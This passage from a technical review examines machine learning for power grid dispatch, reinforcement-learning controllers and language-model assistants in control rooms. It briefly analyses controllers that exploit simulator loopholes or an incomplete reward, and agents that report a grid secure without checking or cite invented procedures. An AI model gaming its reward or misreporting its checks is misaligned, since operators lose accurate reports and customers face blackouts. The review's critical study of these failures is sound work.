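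Machine learning can help more with unit commitment, because running an unneeded plant costs money, while enforcing an unneeded constraint does not. On a 500-bus network, the best fixed schedule cost 10.1% more than the solver's. A model's schedules failed on all 30 test days until a repair step switched on extra plants where needed. The repaired schedules worked on all 30 days and came within 0.2% of the solver's cost.

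The third option is to replace the solver with a neural network, often called a surrogate or optimization proxy, that predicts plant outputs directly from demand. This is the fastest option but also the riskiest, because an ordinary neural network does not enforce the limits. When Kazemi and Kazemtabrizi tried it on the 118-bus network, all 3,000 answers broke either a limit or the power balance by more than a very small tolerance. Penalising violations during training makes them less likely but does not rule them out.

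*Scaling Laws of Machine Learning for Optimal Power Flow* (2026) found that prediction error falls steadily with more data and computing power, but constraint violations shrink much more slowly. In the DC version of optimal power flow, going from 100 to 40,000 training examples did little to make the answers satisfy all the constraints.

### Repairing an answer by projection

Projection replaces the model's answer p̂ with the nearest dispatch that respects all the limits:

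minimise Σ (pᵢ − p̂ᵢ)², subject to the same constraints as before

In the two-plant example, A has to drop to 200 MW, and B has to rise to 100 MW to keep the balance. The cost rises from 9,760 to 10,000 an hour, and the repaired answer happens to be the optimum.

That result is luck, because projection does not take prices into account. If there were another plant at B that cost 100 per MWh and the model left it at zero, the nearest feasible dispatch would split the missing 6 MW equally between the two plants at B, giving 200, 97 and 3 MW. This would cost 10,120 an hour, or 1.2% more than necessary. Projection also doesn't correct a dispatch that is feasible but wasteful. If the model's output for the original two plants were 190 and 110 MW, projection would leave it unchanged, although it costs 10,400 an hour.

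Liu and colleagues measured the effects of projection on the 300-bus DC network. It nearly eliminated the violations, but increased the calculation time from 0.5 to 11.3 milliseconds and the average cost gap from 0.02% to 0.56%. The extra milliseconds don't matter for a dispatch that runs every five minutes, but the extra cost might, because half a percent of a large grid's fuel bill is a lot of money.

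Repair is harder with the full AC equations, which describe how alternating current behaves and make the feasible region curved. Liu and colleagues tested a method that falls back on a conventional solver when an answer breaks a limit. Every test case needed the fallback. On the 300-bus network, it took about 1.6 seconds, compared with 18 milliseconds for the prediction alone, and it failed in 108 of 1,000 cases. *Scaling Up Nonlinear Constraint Enforcement in Neural Networks via Adaptive Screening* (2026) reduces the computation needed for AC projection by ignoring line limits that the predicted answer is far from reaching. Its method kept about 22 of 372 line-flow constraints on average, and violations were still low with almost no increase in cost.

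The value of repair was clearest when Liu and colleagues tested models trained under normal conditions on a heavily loaded version of the 118-bus network with different operating limits, another case of distribution shift. In the AC version, an ordinary neural network's prediction error rose from 0.3% to 87%. Penalising violations during training didn't prevent the collapse, and many of the infeasible dispatches again appeared to cost less than the optimum. Only the methods with projection or solver recovery kept violations low. Both had access to the new limits, so the low violations are due to the repair step and are little evidence of how well the underlying model generalised.

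### Guarantees for the worst case

A model can pass thousands of tests and still fail badly on a case that nobody tried. *Learning Optimal Power Flow* (Venzke, Qu and colleagues, 2020) introduced a way to find a neural network's worst case in DC dispatch. Each unit in the network outputs max(z, 0), where z is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. The output is therefore either zero or z, and a yes-or-no variable can represent which. This turns the network into a set of linear equations with yes-or-no variables, much like unit commitment. A solver can then search all demand levels within a stated range for the one that causes the largest violation. If the search finishes, it proves that no demand level in that range causes a larger one.

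Venzke and colleagues let each load vary between 60% and 100% of its maximum and compared the proven worst case with what ordinary testing had found. For generator limits, the largest violations were:

| Network | Average over test cases | Worst in 100,000 samples | Proven worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 0.2 MW | 4 MW | 24 MW |
| 118 buses | 8 MW | 149 MW | 998 MW |
| 300 buses | 15 MW | 475 MW | 3,659 MW |

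On the 118-bus network, the proven worst case is nearly a quarter of maximum demand. For the 57-bus network, a proof shows that no demand in the range could overload a line.

The worst cases lay at the edges of the range of conditions. In three networks, narrowing the range by eight percentage points at each end cut every worst-case figure to less than a fifth of its original value. Developers can therefore train a model on a wider range of conditions than they let it handle. The guarantee holds only inside the stated range and for the network the model was trained on, so relying on it requires a runtime check that conditions are still in that range and the network is still the same.

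Extending these proofs to AC physics took several years. In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) calculated upper bounds on the worst violations and penalised them during training. They applied this method to two designs on networks of 57 to 793 buses. The first predicts generator settings, then runs a power flow calculation to find the resulting voltages and flows. Its answers balance supply and demand exactly, and it was 40 to 140 times faster than a conventional solver, but the method could bound only its generator outputs and voltages. The second predicts all the voltages directly. It was 6,780 to 60,397 times faster than the solver, and they could verify every type of operating limit, but its answers didn't quite match demand at each bus.

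The new training reduced the worst cases but did not eliminate them. In the design with the power flow step, generator voltages on some networks could still be outside their limits by up to 0.1 per unit (a tenth of the nominal voltage), which is a large error for a control room even if it is rare.

Worst-case analysis can also be too pessimistic to be useful. Klamkin and colleagues note that earlier work, including *Compact Optimality Verification for Optimization Proxies* (2024), found that models with an average cost gap below 1% can have a worst-case gap above 100%. An operator who rejected every such model would lose a lot of speed because of a few bad cases. Klamkin and colleagues propose checking each answer as it arrives. One network predicts a dispatch, and a second predicts a lower bound on the cost of any dispatch. If the predicted dispatch's cost is close enough to that bound,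 the system accepts it. Otherwise, it calls a conventional solver.

The two-plant example shows how a lower bound works. If B supplied everything, the cost would be 60 × 300 = 18,000 an hour. Each megawatt from A saves 40, and the line can carry at most 200 MW from A, so no valid dispatch can cost less than 18,000 − 40 × 200 = 10,000. An answer of 190 MW from A and 110 MW from B costs 10,400, which is 4% above the bound. With a tolerance of 2%, the system would send this case to the solver.

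On a 9,241-bus model of the European transmission grid, this hybrid was 925 times faster than the conventional solver, with a cost gap of at most 1%. But the guarantee covers only cost, and line overloads are penalized rather than forbidden. If the penalty were 1,000 per megawatt on a system that costs 1 million an hour, a 10 MW overload would add 10,000 to the hourly cost and could still fit within the 1% tolerance. Operators who use such a system should check line limits separately.

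### Results on larger networks

The 2025 and 2026 studies are hard to compare because they solve different problems and use different baselines:

| Study | Network | Speed-up | Broken limits | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kazemi and Kazemtabrizi, predicting constraints | 500 buses, DC with N-1 | about 80,000× | 4.6% of cases before repair | near zero |
| Kazemi and Kazemtabrizi, unit commitment | 500 buses, DC with N-1 | 16× | none after repair | 0.2% |
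| Klamkin and colleagues, hybrid solver | 9,241 buses, DC without N-1 | 925× | overloads penalised but possible | at most 1%, penalties included |
| Giraud and colleagues, with power flow step | 57 to 793 buses, AC without N-1 | 40–140× | minor on average | at most about 4% |
| Giraud and colleagues, predicting voltages | 57 to 793 buses, AC without N-1 | 6,780–60,397× | minor on average, with small mismatches in demand | at most about 4% |

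The largest speed-ups matter more for studies that simulate many cases than for a single dispatch in a control room. Klamkin and colleagues timed a batch of 240,000 cases, running the neural networks on a high-end graphics processor and the conventional solver on 24 ordinary processors. The solver took 711 seconds, or about 0.07 seconds of processor time per case, which is already fast enough for a single dispatch. An operator might need the extra speed to simulate the next day under 10,000 different combinations of wind, sun and demand. An occasional poor answer also does less harm in such a study than in an instruction to a power plant.

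*Physics-Informed Graph Learning Acceleration for Large-Scale AC-OPF with Topology Changes* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) came closer to real operation by testing its method on a model of the real Korean grid, with about 4,500 buses and 6,000 lines. The team included staff of Korea Power Exchange, the country's system operator. Across the large networks tested, the method solved AC optimal power flow up to 66 times faster than the comparison methods. On the Korean grid it satisfied at least 99% of constraints on average, but this is less safe than it sounds, because 1% of 6,000 line limits is 60 lines. When the network's layout changes, the system can update the model in under a minute, but operators most need a correct answer in the minute after a line trips.

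Large grids and unfamiliar layouts remain difficult for learned models in general. *LUMINA* (Jin, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared eight types of neural network on AC problems and found that both prediction errors and violations grew with grid size. Violations also increased when a single model had to cover several grids.

### What is lost without AC physics or N-1 security

The DC simplification fixes every voltage at its nominal value and ignores the energy that lines lose as heat. If the line from A to B loses 2% of its 200 MW, B receives 196 MW and is 4 MW short. DC models also leave out reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment without delivering energy but is essential for holding up voltage. It takes up room on the line, whose true limit applies to

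√(P² + Q²)

where P is the active power that does useful work and Q the reactive power. If the limit is 200 and the line carries 200 MW of active power plus 60 units of reactive power, the total is about 209, an overload of 4%. A model trained on DC solutions will treat this dispatch as perfect, and projecting it onto the DC limits won't change it. AC models have trouble here too. Even with 35,000 training examples, reactive power remained the largest source of violations for every method that Liu and colleagues tested in their data study.

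Leaving out N-1 security is potentially more dangerous, because the problem may not show until equipment fails. Suppose the 200 MW connection between A and B consists of two identical circuits, each rated at 100 MW. If one fails while the connection is carrying 200 MW, the other has to carry twice its rating and will probably trip too. If the circuits have no higher emergency rating, the secure dispatch is 100 MW from A and 200 MW from B, at a cost of 14,000 an hour. A model that ignores N-1 would appear to save 4,000 an hour by giving up protection against a single fault.

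Few of these studies cover both AC physics and N-1 constraints. Kazemi and Kazemtabrizi include N-1 constraints but use DC physics, Giraud and colleagues use AC physics but omit N-1 constraints, and Liu and colleagues leave N-1 failures to future work. Until learned models handle both, an operator can run a full AC and N-1 check on the dispatch a model produces before sending any instructions. This check takes longer than the prediction but far less time than solving the problem from scratch.

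## AI systems that switch lines, control voltage and run batteries

A learned controller takes control actions itself, such as opening a switch, cutting off customers or discharging a battery, rather than only proposing a dispatch. It learns from data or simulation which actions to take. Researchers usually train it with reinforcement learning, and almost all published results for power grids come from simulators.

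### Learning by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, a controller tries actions, and those that score well become more likely. This suits the task of rerouting power to relieve an overloaded line. Lines meet in a substation at metal bars called busbars, and many substations have two, joined by a switch called a coupler. Opening the coupler splits the substation into two nodes, which changes the paths that power can take. *Managing power grids through topology actions* (2023) gives an example in which one such split clears an overload. Switching costs very little, whereas paying one power plant to produce less and another to produce more can be expensive.

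Training repeats the same steps millions of times:

1. The controller receives an observation, such as the loading of every line, the positions of the switches, and current generation and demand.
2. It picks an action. It can split or rejoin a substation, connect or disconnect a line, change a plant's output, or do nothing.
3. The simulator calculates the new power flows and moves on five minutes, with new demand and weather. Lines that stay overloaded for too long trip.
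4. The simulator calculates a reward.

Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026), in *Learning to Run Power Networks*, compared six reward formulas. One of them is

R = exp(−u − 0.5 × n)

where n is the number of disconnected lines and u measures how heavily loaded the grid is. If no line is over its limit, u is the loading of the fullest line minus 0.5, or zero if that is negative. If some lines are over their limits, u is the sum of (loading − 0.5) over those lines. With one line at 110% of its limit, the reward is exp(−0.6), or 0.55. If a split brings the fullest line down to 95%, the reward rises to 0.64. Disconnecting a line might bring the fullest one down to 90%, but the penalty for the missing line would reduce the reward to 0.41.

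Training aims to maximise the total of present and future rewards:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less. At first the actions are close to random, and most simulated weeks end in a blackout. The training algorithm then adjusts the controller's neural network to favour actions that led to higher totals.

The same procedure can train a controller for voltage emergencies. After a short circuit, voltage normally recovers quickly, but stalled air-conditioner motors can draw so much current that they keep voltage low for many seconds. Conventional relays disconnect a fixed block of customers once voltage has been too low for a set time. A learned controller could use voltage measurements from across the region to choose where to cut demand and by how much. Its reward would fall with low voltage and with every megawatt cut. The penalty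 for cutting demand has to be large enough to prevent needless disconnections but small enough that the controller acts in time.

For a battery, the observation might include the charge level, prices and forecasts. The action is how fast to charge or discharge, and the reward is revenue minus costs. At a wind or solar plant, the controller can set the plant's output and reactive power, with a reward for energy delivered and a penalty for voltage outside the limits.

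### The Learning to Run a Power Network competitions

RTE, the French system operator, and its partners held these competitions between 2019 and 2023. The first used a small network with 20 lines and five generators. According to *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022), the winning team trained its controller first by imitation and then with reinforcement learning. The organisers concluded in *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019) that real-time switching by a trained controller was possible but still well short of optimal.

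*Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes a much harder round, held in 2020, that attracted over 300 participants. Controllers had to run a simulated grid for a week, or 2,016 five-minute steps, and failed as soon as any customers lost power. They had more than 70,000 switching actions to choose from and could also adjust power plants. The rules limited how often they could act on the same equipment and made them wait a few hours before reconnecting a failed line. On the robustness track, an automated opponent disconnected heavily loaded lines at random times. The adaptability track tested controllers on generation mixes they had not seen in training.

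Each track had 24 test weeks. A controller scored −100 for an immediate blackout, 0 for lasting as long as one that did nothing, and 80 for completing the week. It could earn up to 20 more points for reducing operating costs, but no team earned any of these.

A team from the Chinese technology company Baidu won both tracks, with average scores of 59.26 and 51.06. But the runner-up on the adaptability track scored 49.32 with a simple expert system that simulated actions from a list of 200. The teams that used reinforcement learning also simulated their best candidate actions before choosing one. In nine of the 24 robustness weeks, mostly in winter when demand was high, no controller kept the grid supplied to the end. The same was true of seven adaptability weeks, all with high shares of renewables.

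Zetto and colleagues report that programs without reinforcement learning reached the top three several times in later competition rounds. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Power Network Topology Control* (2023) described the whole field as still at its very beginning and warned that many methods were partly tuned to the competitions.

### Simulation results since 2025

Zetto and colleagues went back to the 14-substation network of the first competition with a method based on AlphaZero, DeepMind's system for board games. When a line gets close to its limit, the program searches through sequences of switching actions in the simulator and looks for the one that keeps the grid running longest. A neural network learns from these searches. Each test lasted up to 8,064 steps, or 28 days:

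| Controller | Average share of the 28 days survived |
|---|---|
| No action | 10.5% |
| Basic reinforcement learning, adjusting power plants | 20.7% |
| Basic reinforcement learning, switching | 40.3% |
| Best reinforcement learning without tree search | 91.8% |
| Tree search, exponential reward above | 92.8% |
| Tree search, one point per step survived | 98.4% |

The researchers say the last result effectively solves this benchmark, but it would be a terrible record for a real grid. If the failed runs ended halfway through on average, 98.4% would mean a blackout in about one 28-day period in 32. The figure also averages the best point reached in each of four training runs, which somewhat overstates the method's performance.

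Simpler designs did better in several of the tests. With a reward that combined four objectives, the grid kept running for 4,484 steps, compared with 7,937 with the one-point reward. Controllers that observed only line loadings learned faster and more steadily than those with full data. A search with no learned guidance kept the grid running for 7,220 steps, almost as long as the original guided version, which lasted 7,250. Zetto and colleagues suggest that search and physics-based rules may matter more than the learned policy.

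The other open problem is how realistic the simulators are. *RL2Grid* (2025), which presents a set of test tasks designed with major system operators, says simulators need to become more realistic before methods like these can go into service.

### Trials and live use

The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's HADREC project, with funding from the US energy research agency ARPA-E, aims to use reinforcement learning to help grids withstand large disturbances and extreme events. In *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms*, Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues (2021) describe the project as ongoing and give no test results. They present it both as real-time control and as an example of an AI assistant for operators, so it is unclear how much it was meant to do on its own. They also say that, to their knowledge, very little of the AI research on the US grid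 had reached live operation.

*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) offers one of the few direct comparisons between a simulator and real equipment. It examines a learned controller for a heating network at a German research factory, with two gas-fired heat-and-power units, a boiler and heat storage. Controlling this network has a lot in common with running a battery, although it is not a power grid.

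| | Rules, simulated | Learned, simulated | Rules, real | Learned, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall below target temperature (°C) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Average run of a heat-and-power unit (hours) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |

The learned controller was 18% cheaper than the rules in the simulator but 4% more expensive in the factory. The factory tests lasted only three days each and started from different conditions, so the cost difference may not mean much. The temperature shortfall is harder to dismiss because it was three times as large as under the rules. This happened even though the team had calibrated the simulator on real data, to within about 6% for electricity and 5% for gas.

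For batteries, Lademann and colleagues cite a 2022 demonstration of reinforcement learning in a scale-model factory, a setting very different from that of a large battery supporting a grid.

The switching tools in live use are mostly conventional. TenneT, the Dutch system operator, has deployed an advisory tool for nine substations on a congested part of its 110-kilovolt grid. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, explains that it calculates the flows for every relevant layout, filters the results, and looks for day-long plans that balance line loading against the amount of switching. Simple plans could often reduce the loading of congested lines by 10–20%. The first deployment used a fixed shortlist of plans, because computing new ones every day took too long and operators would have had to study each unfamiliar plan before using it. The operator makes the choice, and *Advancing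 Power Grid Decision-Making* notes that advice still goes only from the tool to the operator.

NESO's late-2025 review, *Network Topology Optimisation*, found switching tools partly developed and in operation at 13 system operators. A handful were in the early stages of adding machine learning. None of the tools could handle line limits, voltage and stability together automatically, accurately and at scale. One conventional tool in North America had saved $100 million in congestion costs. NESO estimates that planning two or three switching actions together could save a further 1–3% of Britain's balancing costs, and it gives a figure of £75 million a year. That is the top of the range. With balancing costs of about £2.5 billion, the bottom is about £25 million.

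Switzerland has gone further towards active control, though for balancing energy rather than switching. Swissgrid (2026) reports that an AI "autopilot", which went live between January and May 2025, predicts how much balancing energy the grid will need, selects the cheapest offers and activates them automatically. Operators regularly check the results. Swissgrid doesn't say that the tool uses reinforcement learning, so its success is evidence for automation in general, not for the controllers in the competitions.

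### Rewards that leave out important costs

Training does not teach a controller to avoid a cost that is missing from its reward. Suppose a battery buys 100 MWh at 40 per MWh, loses 10% of the energy, and sells the remaining 90 MWh at 50. The profit is 90 × 50 − 100 × 40 = 500. If wear costs 10 for each MWh sold, the trade actually loses 400, but a reward that omits wear would train the controller to repeat it whenever possible. In the German factory, the learned controller frequently switched the heat storage between charging and discharging, yet did not take advantage of changing electricity prices. Lademann and colleagues attribute this mainly to missing forecasts, the weights in the reward and the discounting of future rewards.

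Conventional optimisers can leave out the same factors. In *Feedback-Driven Topology Optimization in Transmission Grids*, Gardner, Preuschoff and colleagues (2026) say that current switching software can't directly consider factors such as equipment wear, switching order and staff availability. On a test grid modelled on Germany's, their optimiser proposed 76 switching actions within 12 hours. After a person edited the plan, it needed 10 actions and the result was only 0.2% worse.

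Rare disasters are harder to include, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a controller can save 1,000 a day by running lines closer to their limits, but this adds a 1 in 10,000 chance each day of a blackout that costs 50 million. The average daily result is

1,000 − 50,000,000 / 10,000 = −4,000

so the cautious policy is better. Now suppose the developers set the blackout penalty at only 1 million, perhaps because very large penalties make training unstable. The risky policy then appears to gain

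1,000 − 1,000,000 / 10,000 = +900

a day, and successful training will produce a reckless controller. Even the correct penalty may not help if training is too short. Over 2,000 simulated days of the risky policy, there is an 82% chance that no blackout happens at all, and running close to the limits then looks like free money. Developers can train for longer or add rare events on purpose, but only if the simulator is able to produce them.

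### Errors in the simulator

A controller can also learn to exploit loopholes in the simulator during training. Suppose the simulator trips a line after 15 minutes of continuous overload and resets the clock whenever the loading drops below the limit. A controller could learn to overload the line for ten minutes, relieve it for five and start again. The simulated line would never trip, but a real conductor would stay hot between overloads and could sag into a tree.

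Other errors hide dangers completely. Cassiadoro and colleagues describe a disturbance in Europe in which a busbar coupler split a substation in two. Several lines overloaded, and within 20 seconds the grid had broken into two islands. System studies had neglected this kind of failure because their models often treat a substation as a single point. A controller trained on such a model could not learn to avoid such failures, which is worrying because many of these controllers split substations themselves.

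### Unfamiliar grids and late measurements

Distribution shift also affects learned controllers, and NESO lists fragility to network changes among the weaknesses of machine learning for switching. The 2020 competition tested a mild form of this. Training data covered renewable shares of 10–30%, and the failed adaptability weeks had shares of 27% or 32%. Since 27% is within the training range, unfamiliar renewable shares can't explain all the failures. Some of these weeks may have been very hard.

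Competition controllers also received the complete state of the grid at every step. A real controller depends on sensors and a state estimator, and its data can be late or wrong. In a voltage emergency, even a half-second delay can lead to the wrong action. Suppose voltage is rising each second by 10% of its normal value, and the controller cuts demand whenever voltage is below 90% of normal. If a reading of 86% arrives half a second late, the controller will disconnect customers unnecessarily, because voltage has already risen to 91%.

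### Actions that use up later options

An action that is safe now can still cause trouble later. If a battery empties itself at 5 pm to relieve a line, it can't help when demand peaks at 7 pm. *Data-Assimilation-Assisted Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Control under Load Uncertainty* (2026) reports this weakness in a simple rule-based controller, which reacted to current demand without managing stored energy or accounting for later effects. The controller occasionally did worse when given the true demand than when given estimates.

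Reinforcement learning should in principle handle this better because it takes future rewards into account, but the discount factor, γ, gives later rewards less weight. With γ = 0.99 and five-minute steps, a blackout 24 hours away has 0.99²⁸⁸, or about 5.5%, of the weight of an immediate one. Raising γ to 0.999 increases this to 75%, but the training algorithm then has to identify which of hundreds of earlier actions caused the blackout.

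Switching can also limit what an operator can do next, because they may have to wait before using the same equipment again. NESO warns that carrying out only part of an optimal set of actions can have a completely different effect from carrying out all of it. If the second of three breakers fails to open, the grid may be stuck in a layout that nobody has checked.

### Learned or conventional control

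The main attraction of a learned controller is its speed, since most of the computing happens during training. It may also find useful actions that people miss. Cassiadoro and colleagues say that operators underuse switching because their usual software doesn't analyse it. In the 2020 competition, more than a fifth of the Baidu controller's action sequences combined two or three substation changes. Marot and colleagues argue that the best controllers could extend what operators know about their grid's flexibility.

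Conventional software can find many of the same actions, though. *Transmission Topology Optimization*, from the US government's Idaho National Laboratory, rates conventional switching optimisation 9 out of 9 for technical readiness. Conventional software is also getting faster. IT Brief UK's *TenneT Netherlands deploys ReFlow for faster grid checks* (2026) reports that TenneT's new analysis platform runs standard security checks at least ten times as fast as before. Engineers can also inspect the limits in an optimiser and change them the same day, while a learned controller may need retraining.

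The case for a learned controller is therefore weak for switching plans made a day ahead. TenneT's operators can wait about an hour for advice, which leaves time for an ordinary search and a full check of the result. The case is stronger for voltage emergencies, where there are only seconds to act and fixed relays may cut off more customers than necessary. But a mistake there does immediate harm, and PNNL's report has no field results showing how often mistakes would happen.

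As with dispatch, a reasonable compromise is to let a learned model propose actions and have conventional software test them before they take effect, much as the competition teams did in 2020. Viebahn and colleagues likewise suggest that later versions of TenneT's tool use machine learning to speed up the calculations.

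## Language models and AI agents in the control room

Engineers train a language model on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. The trained model can answer questions, summarise documents and write computer code. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency and eight partner agencies, defines AI agents as software that can process data, make decisions and start actions on its own. Many agents use a language model to choose each step.

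Control rooms are a plausible place for language models and AI agents because operators have so much to read. *eGridGPT* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) puts the North American reliability standards alone at 1,926 pages, and regional and company procedures bring the total to several thousand. Alarms are a bigger problem in an emergency. A follow-up report, *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024), estimates that Texas transmission operators could face more than 100,000 alarms a day in an event like the February 2021 winter storm, compared with about 1,000 on an average day.

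### How eGridGPT answers a question

eGridGPT is a research project of the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL), now called the National Laboratory of the Rockies. It connects a language model to a digital twin, a simulator that copies the grid's equipment and present condition. Suppose a line has tripped, the line next to it is overloaded, and the operator asks what to do. The design works roughly like this:

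1. The operator types the question. Live measurements, the state estimator's results and studies of possible next failures stream in at the same time.
2. The language model interprets the question together with this data and drafts some options, such as lowering one power plant's output and raising another's. The operator doesn't see them yet.
3. The digital twin simulates the options, and the software passes on only the most workable ones.
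4. The operator assesses these and can add complications, such as a failed communications link. The digital twin then simulates those too.
5. The software records the results and removes any option that could cause serious disruption, such as a major outage.
6. The operator reviews what is left and decides.

Choi and colleagues leave the decision to a person because eGridGPT is not legally accountable and cannot carry out its own suggestions. The second limit is a design choice that a later version could reverse.

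The model also needs the company's own procedures, logs and incident reports. Engineers can train it further on these documents or use retrieval-augmented generation, which looks up relevant passages when someone asks a question. In a common version, software splits the documents into passages and turns each one into a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It does the same with the question and ranks the passages by

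similarity = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

where q is the list for the question and d the list for a passage. The result is close to 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. The software then adds the best matches to the model's input, and the model writes an answer based on them, preferably with references.

The follow-up report adds an orchestrator, which decides what program to run next. If the operator asks for a stability study, the orchestrator writes Python code to fetch the files and run the study. If the results show one outage leading to others, it writes more code to look for a safer dispatch or a switching action.

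The published evidence for all this is thin. The only test in the first report was on a narrower job, matching equipment names in the control room's grid model to those in the planning model. A small open model, Mistral 7B, did this within a minute, while regional staff usually need several weeks. Choi and colleagues then simulated one event with the matched model, and both the power flow on a major path and the frequency at one bus were very close to the control room's version. That is encouraging, but a mismatch at a small substation might not show up in either measurement, and they report no error rate. They also propose testing eGridGPT on the exam that human operators must pass, but give no score.

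By June 2026 the project had an alarm tool that runs on a utility's own computers. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) still lists serious hurdles, including extreme events missing from the AI's training data and grid data that researchers can't use because of confidentiality agreements.

### Outage reviews in California

The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) has gone further with a less ambitious task, reviewing requests to take lines or power plants out of service for maintenance. Companies have to submit these requests in advance, and staff check each one for errors and effects on the grid. CAISO also coordinates reliability for much of the western United States, where it receives more than 500 new generation requests and 200 transmission requests a day, according to Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*. Reviewing a day's requests takes about 40 hours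 of staff time, or roughly three and a half minutes per request.

CAISO's tool, Genie, comes from the software company OATI. *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, by Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, gives the example of a user who asks for maintenance requests that could limit a particular transmission path tomorrow. Genie answers with references to past requests and operating procedures. Genie consists of several agents. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* describes one that picks out keywords from requests and their free-form notes, another that finds similar past outages, and others that write nightly summaries. In July 2025 staff were testing each agent separately so they could trace a wrong answer to its source.

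Genie is now in live use. Khuhro reports that it analyses more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes each night, before reviewers start work, and that finding a procedure takes seconds instead of minutes. Reviewers can see the evidence and still make the final decision.

But Khuhro is a senior vice president at OATI, and the article gives no figures for missed problems or false alarms, which matter more than the eight minutes. Suppose ten requests a night contain a serious error and the tool flags nine of them. Reviewers who keep checking everything may well catch the tenth, but if they start skipping unflagged requests, one serious error gets through every night. When someone asked a 2026 conference panel that included CAISO how to test for missed events, the panel recommended comparing AI with older methods and keeping people as a second line of defence. Human review can serve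 that purpose only if people still check the unflagged cases.

### What the benchmarks test

*PowerBench* (Wang, Yao et al., 2026) tests nine language models, including GPT-5.6-Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 300 questions about a fictional set of 761 devices. Real operating data is confidential, so the benchmark uses two years of synthetic hourly readings and 24,939 synthetic documents that are consistent with one another. The data includes planted faults and cases that almost trigger an alarm rule.

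The questions come in three types. Some ask what happened to a device after an inspection, so the model has to find the report, work out which measurements matter and analyse them. Others ask it to apply a fault rule again under the operating conditions described in a report. The rest ask it to compare several devices. The model had up to 50 tool calls and 300 seconds for each question.

The best model got 74.2% right, so in September 2026 an operator could not rely on unchecked answers to questions of this kind. This score is a poor guide to how next year's model would perform in a control room, because the data is artificial and language models improve quickly. Models differed in how well they found evidence, read the contents, used tools, reasoned and submitted an answer. A low score can mean that a model never found the right document, or that it found the document but drew the wrong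 conclusion, and these two problems need different fixes.

*PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) examines the more dangerous mistake of declaring a grid secure without having checked. The test network has 46 lines and transformers, which gives 1,035 possible pairs of simultaneous failures. An agent may simulate only 80 pairs and must report the 20 worst. It also has two quick tools for ranking pairs, but a high rank doesn't count as evidence. The team tested scripted methods and four language models, including GPT-5.5, under eight sets of operating conditions.

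The scoring separates good guesses from findings supported by simulation. If an agent lists 15 of the true worst 20 pairs but simulated only nine of those, it scores 75% for its list and 45% for the pairs it simulated. The benchmark also counts repeated simulations, badly formed commands and failures to submit a report. Agents differed on these measures as well as in how many dangerous pairs they found.

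The false-safe rate is the share of dangerous pairs missing from the agent's evidence-backed list. The benchmark labels 52 pairs as dangerous, but an agent can report only 20, so even a perfect agent leaves out 32 and scores 62%. The rate is useful for comparing agents, but it is a misleading estimate of how often they would miss a danger in real operation. The test also uses DC physics, so it leaves out voltage problems.

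### How an assistant can mislead an operator

A language model can cite a procedure that doesn't exist. Alex Anderson of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory told the same panel that models invent categories of grid data and sometimes ignore instructions, for example by replying in the wrong query language. Simulation does little to catch an invented procedure, because a digital twin can show that an action is physically safe but not that the rules allow it. Software can block references that match no document in the company's library, but the operator still has to read the cited passage, since a real reference may not support the answer.

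Equipment names cause trouble even without AI. Choi and colleagues found that the control room and the planners often use different names and numbers for the same equipment, and in the worst case names differ between departments of one company. Khuhro points out that a general chatbot may also misread abbreviations, taking COI to mean a certificate of insurance when a western operator means the California-Oregon Intertie. Mistaken units can be just as harmful. A 230-kilovolt line rated at 1,200 amps can carry about 478 megavolt-amperes, so an assistant that reads the 1,200 as megawatts would overstate the limit by a factor of about 2.5.

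Retrieval is particularly prone to returning outdated documents because the similarity formula doesn't account for a document's date or whether it is still in force. If a revised procedure lowers a transfer limit from 1,800 to 1,500 MW and changes nothing else, the old and new versions will score almost the same, and the answer may quote either. The simplest remedy is to remove withdrawn versions from the library and show the effective date beside each quotation.

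An agent can also run the right tool on the wrong grid state, which is harder to notice because every step of the calculation is correct. The follow-up report by Choi and colleagues shows a line that appears to carry 58 MW although the breakers connecting it are marked open. Either the measurement or the breaker status must be wrong. If an agent relies on the breaker status when the line is really in service, it will study a network that doesn't exist, and checking the result against a digital twin that starts from the same data won't reveal the error. Old data can cause a similar error, because a line that trips at 2:02 pm is still in service in a snapshot from 2:00. Every study should therefore show the time of its data and which lines it assumes are out, and the agent should rerun the study if a breaker has opened or closed since then.

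Reports of past incidents can also mislead. Suppose a transformer tripped in March because of a faulty relay and trips again in August because it overheated. The March report matches on equipment, location and alarms, so it will probably come first in a search, and the model may repeat its explanation. An engineer who accepts that diagnosis and switches the transformer back on could destroy it. Old reports are still useful as a list of things to check, if the assistant keeps them visibly separate from today's measurements.

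Disclosing restricted information can cause harm outside the control room, because detailed grid models can show an attacker which equipment to target. CISA also warns that collecting operating data in one place for AI makes it more valuable to steal. eGridGPT therefore uses only open models that run locally, and Latitude Media reports that Genie runs entirely in OATI's own data centres. Experts disagree about whether avoiding the cloud is necessary. Kroposki (2025) states in *Generative AI for Grid Operations* that North American security rules currently allow no cloud services, but Anderson pointed to demonstrated ways to build cloud-based control room applications that comply.

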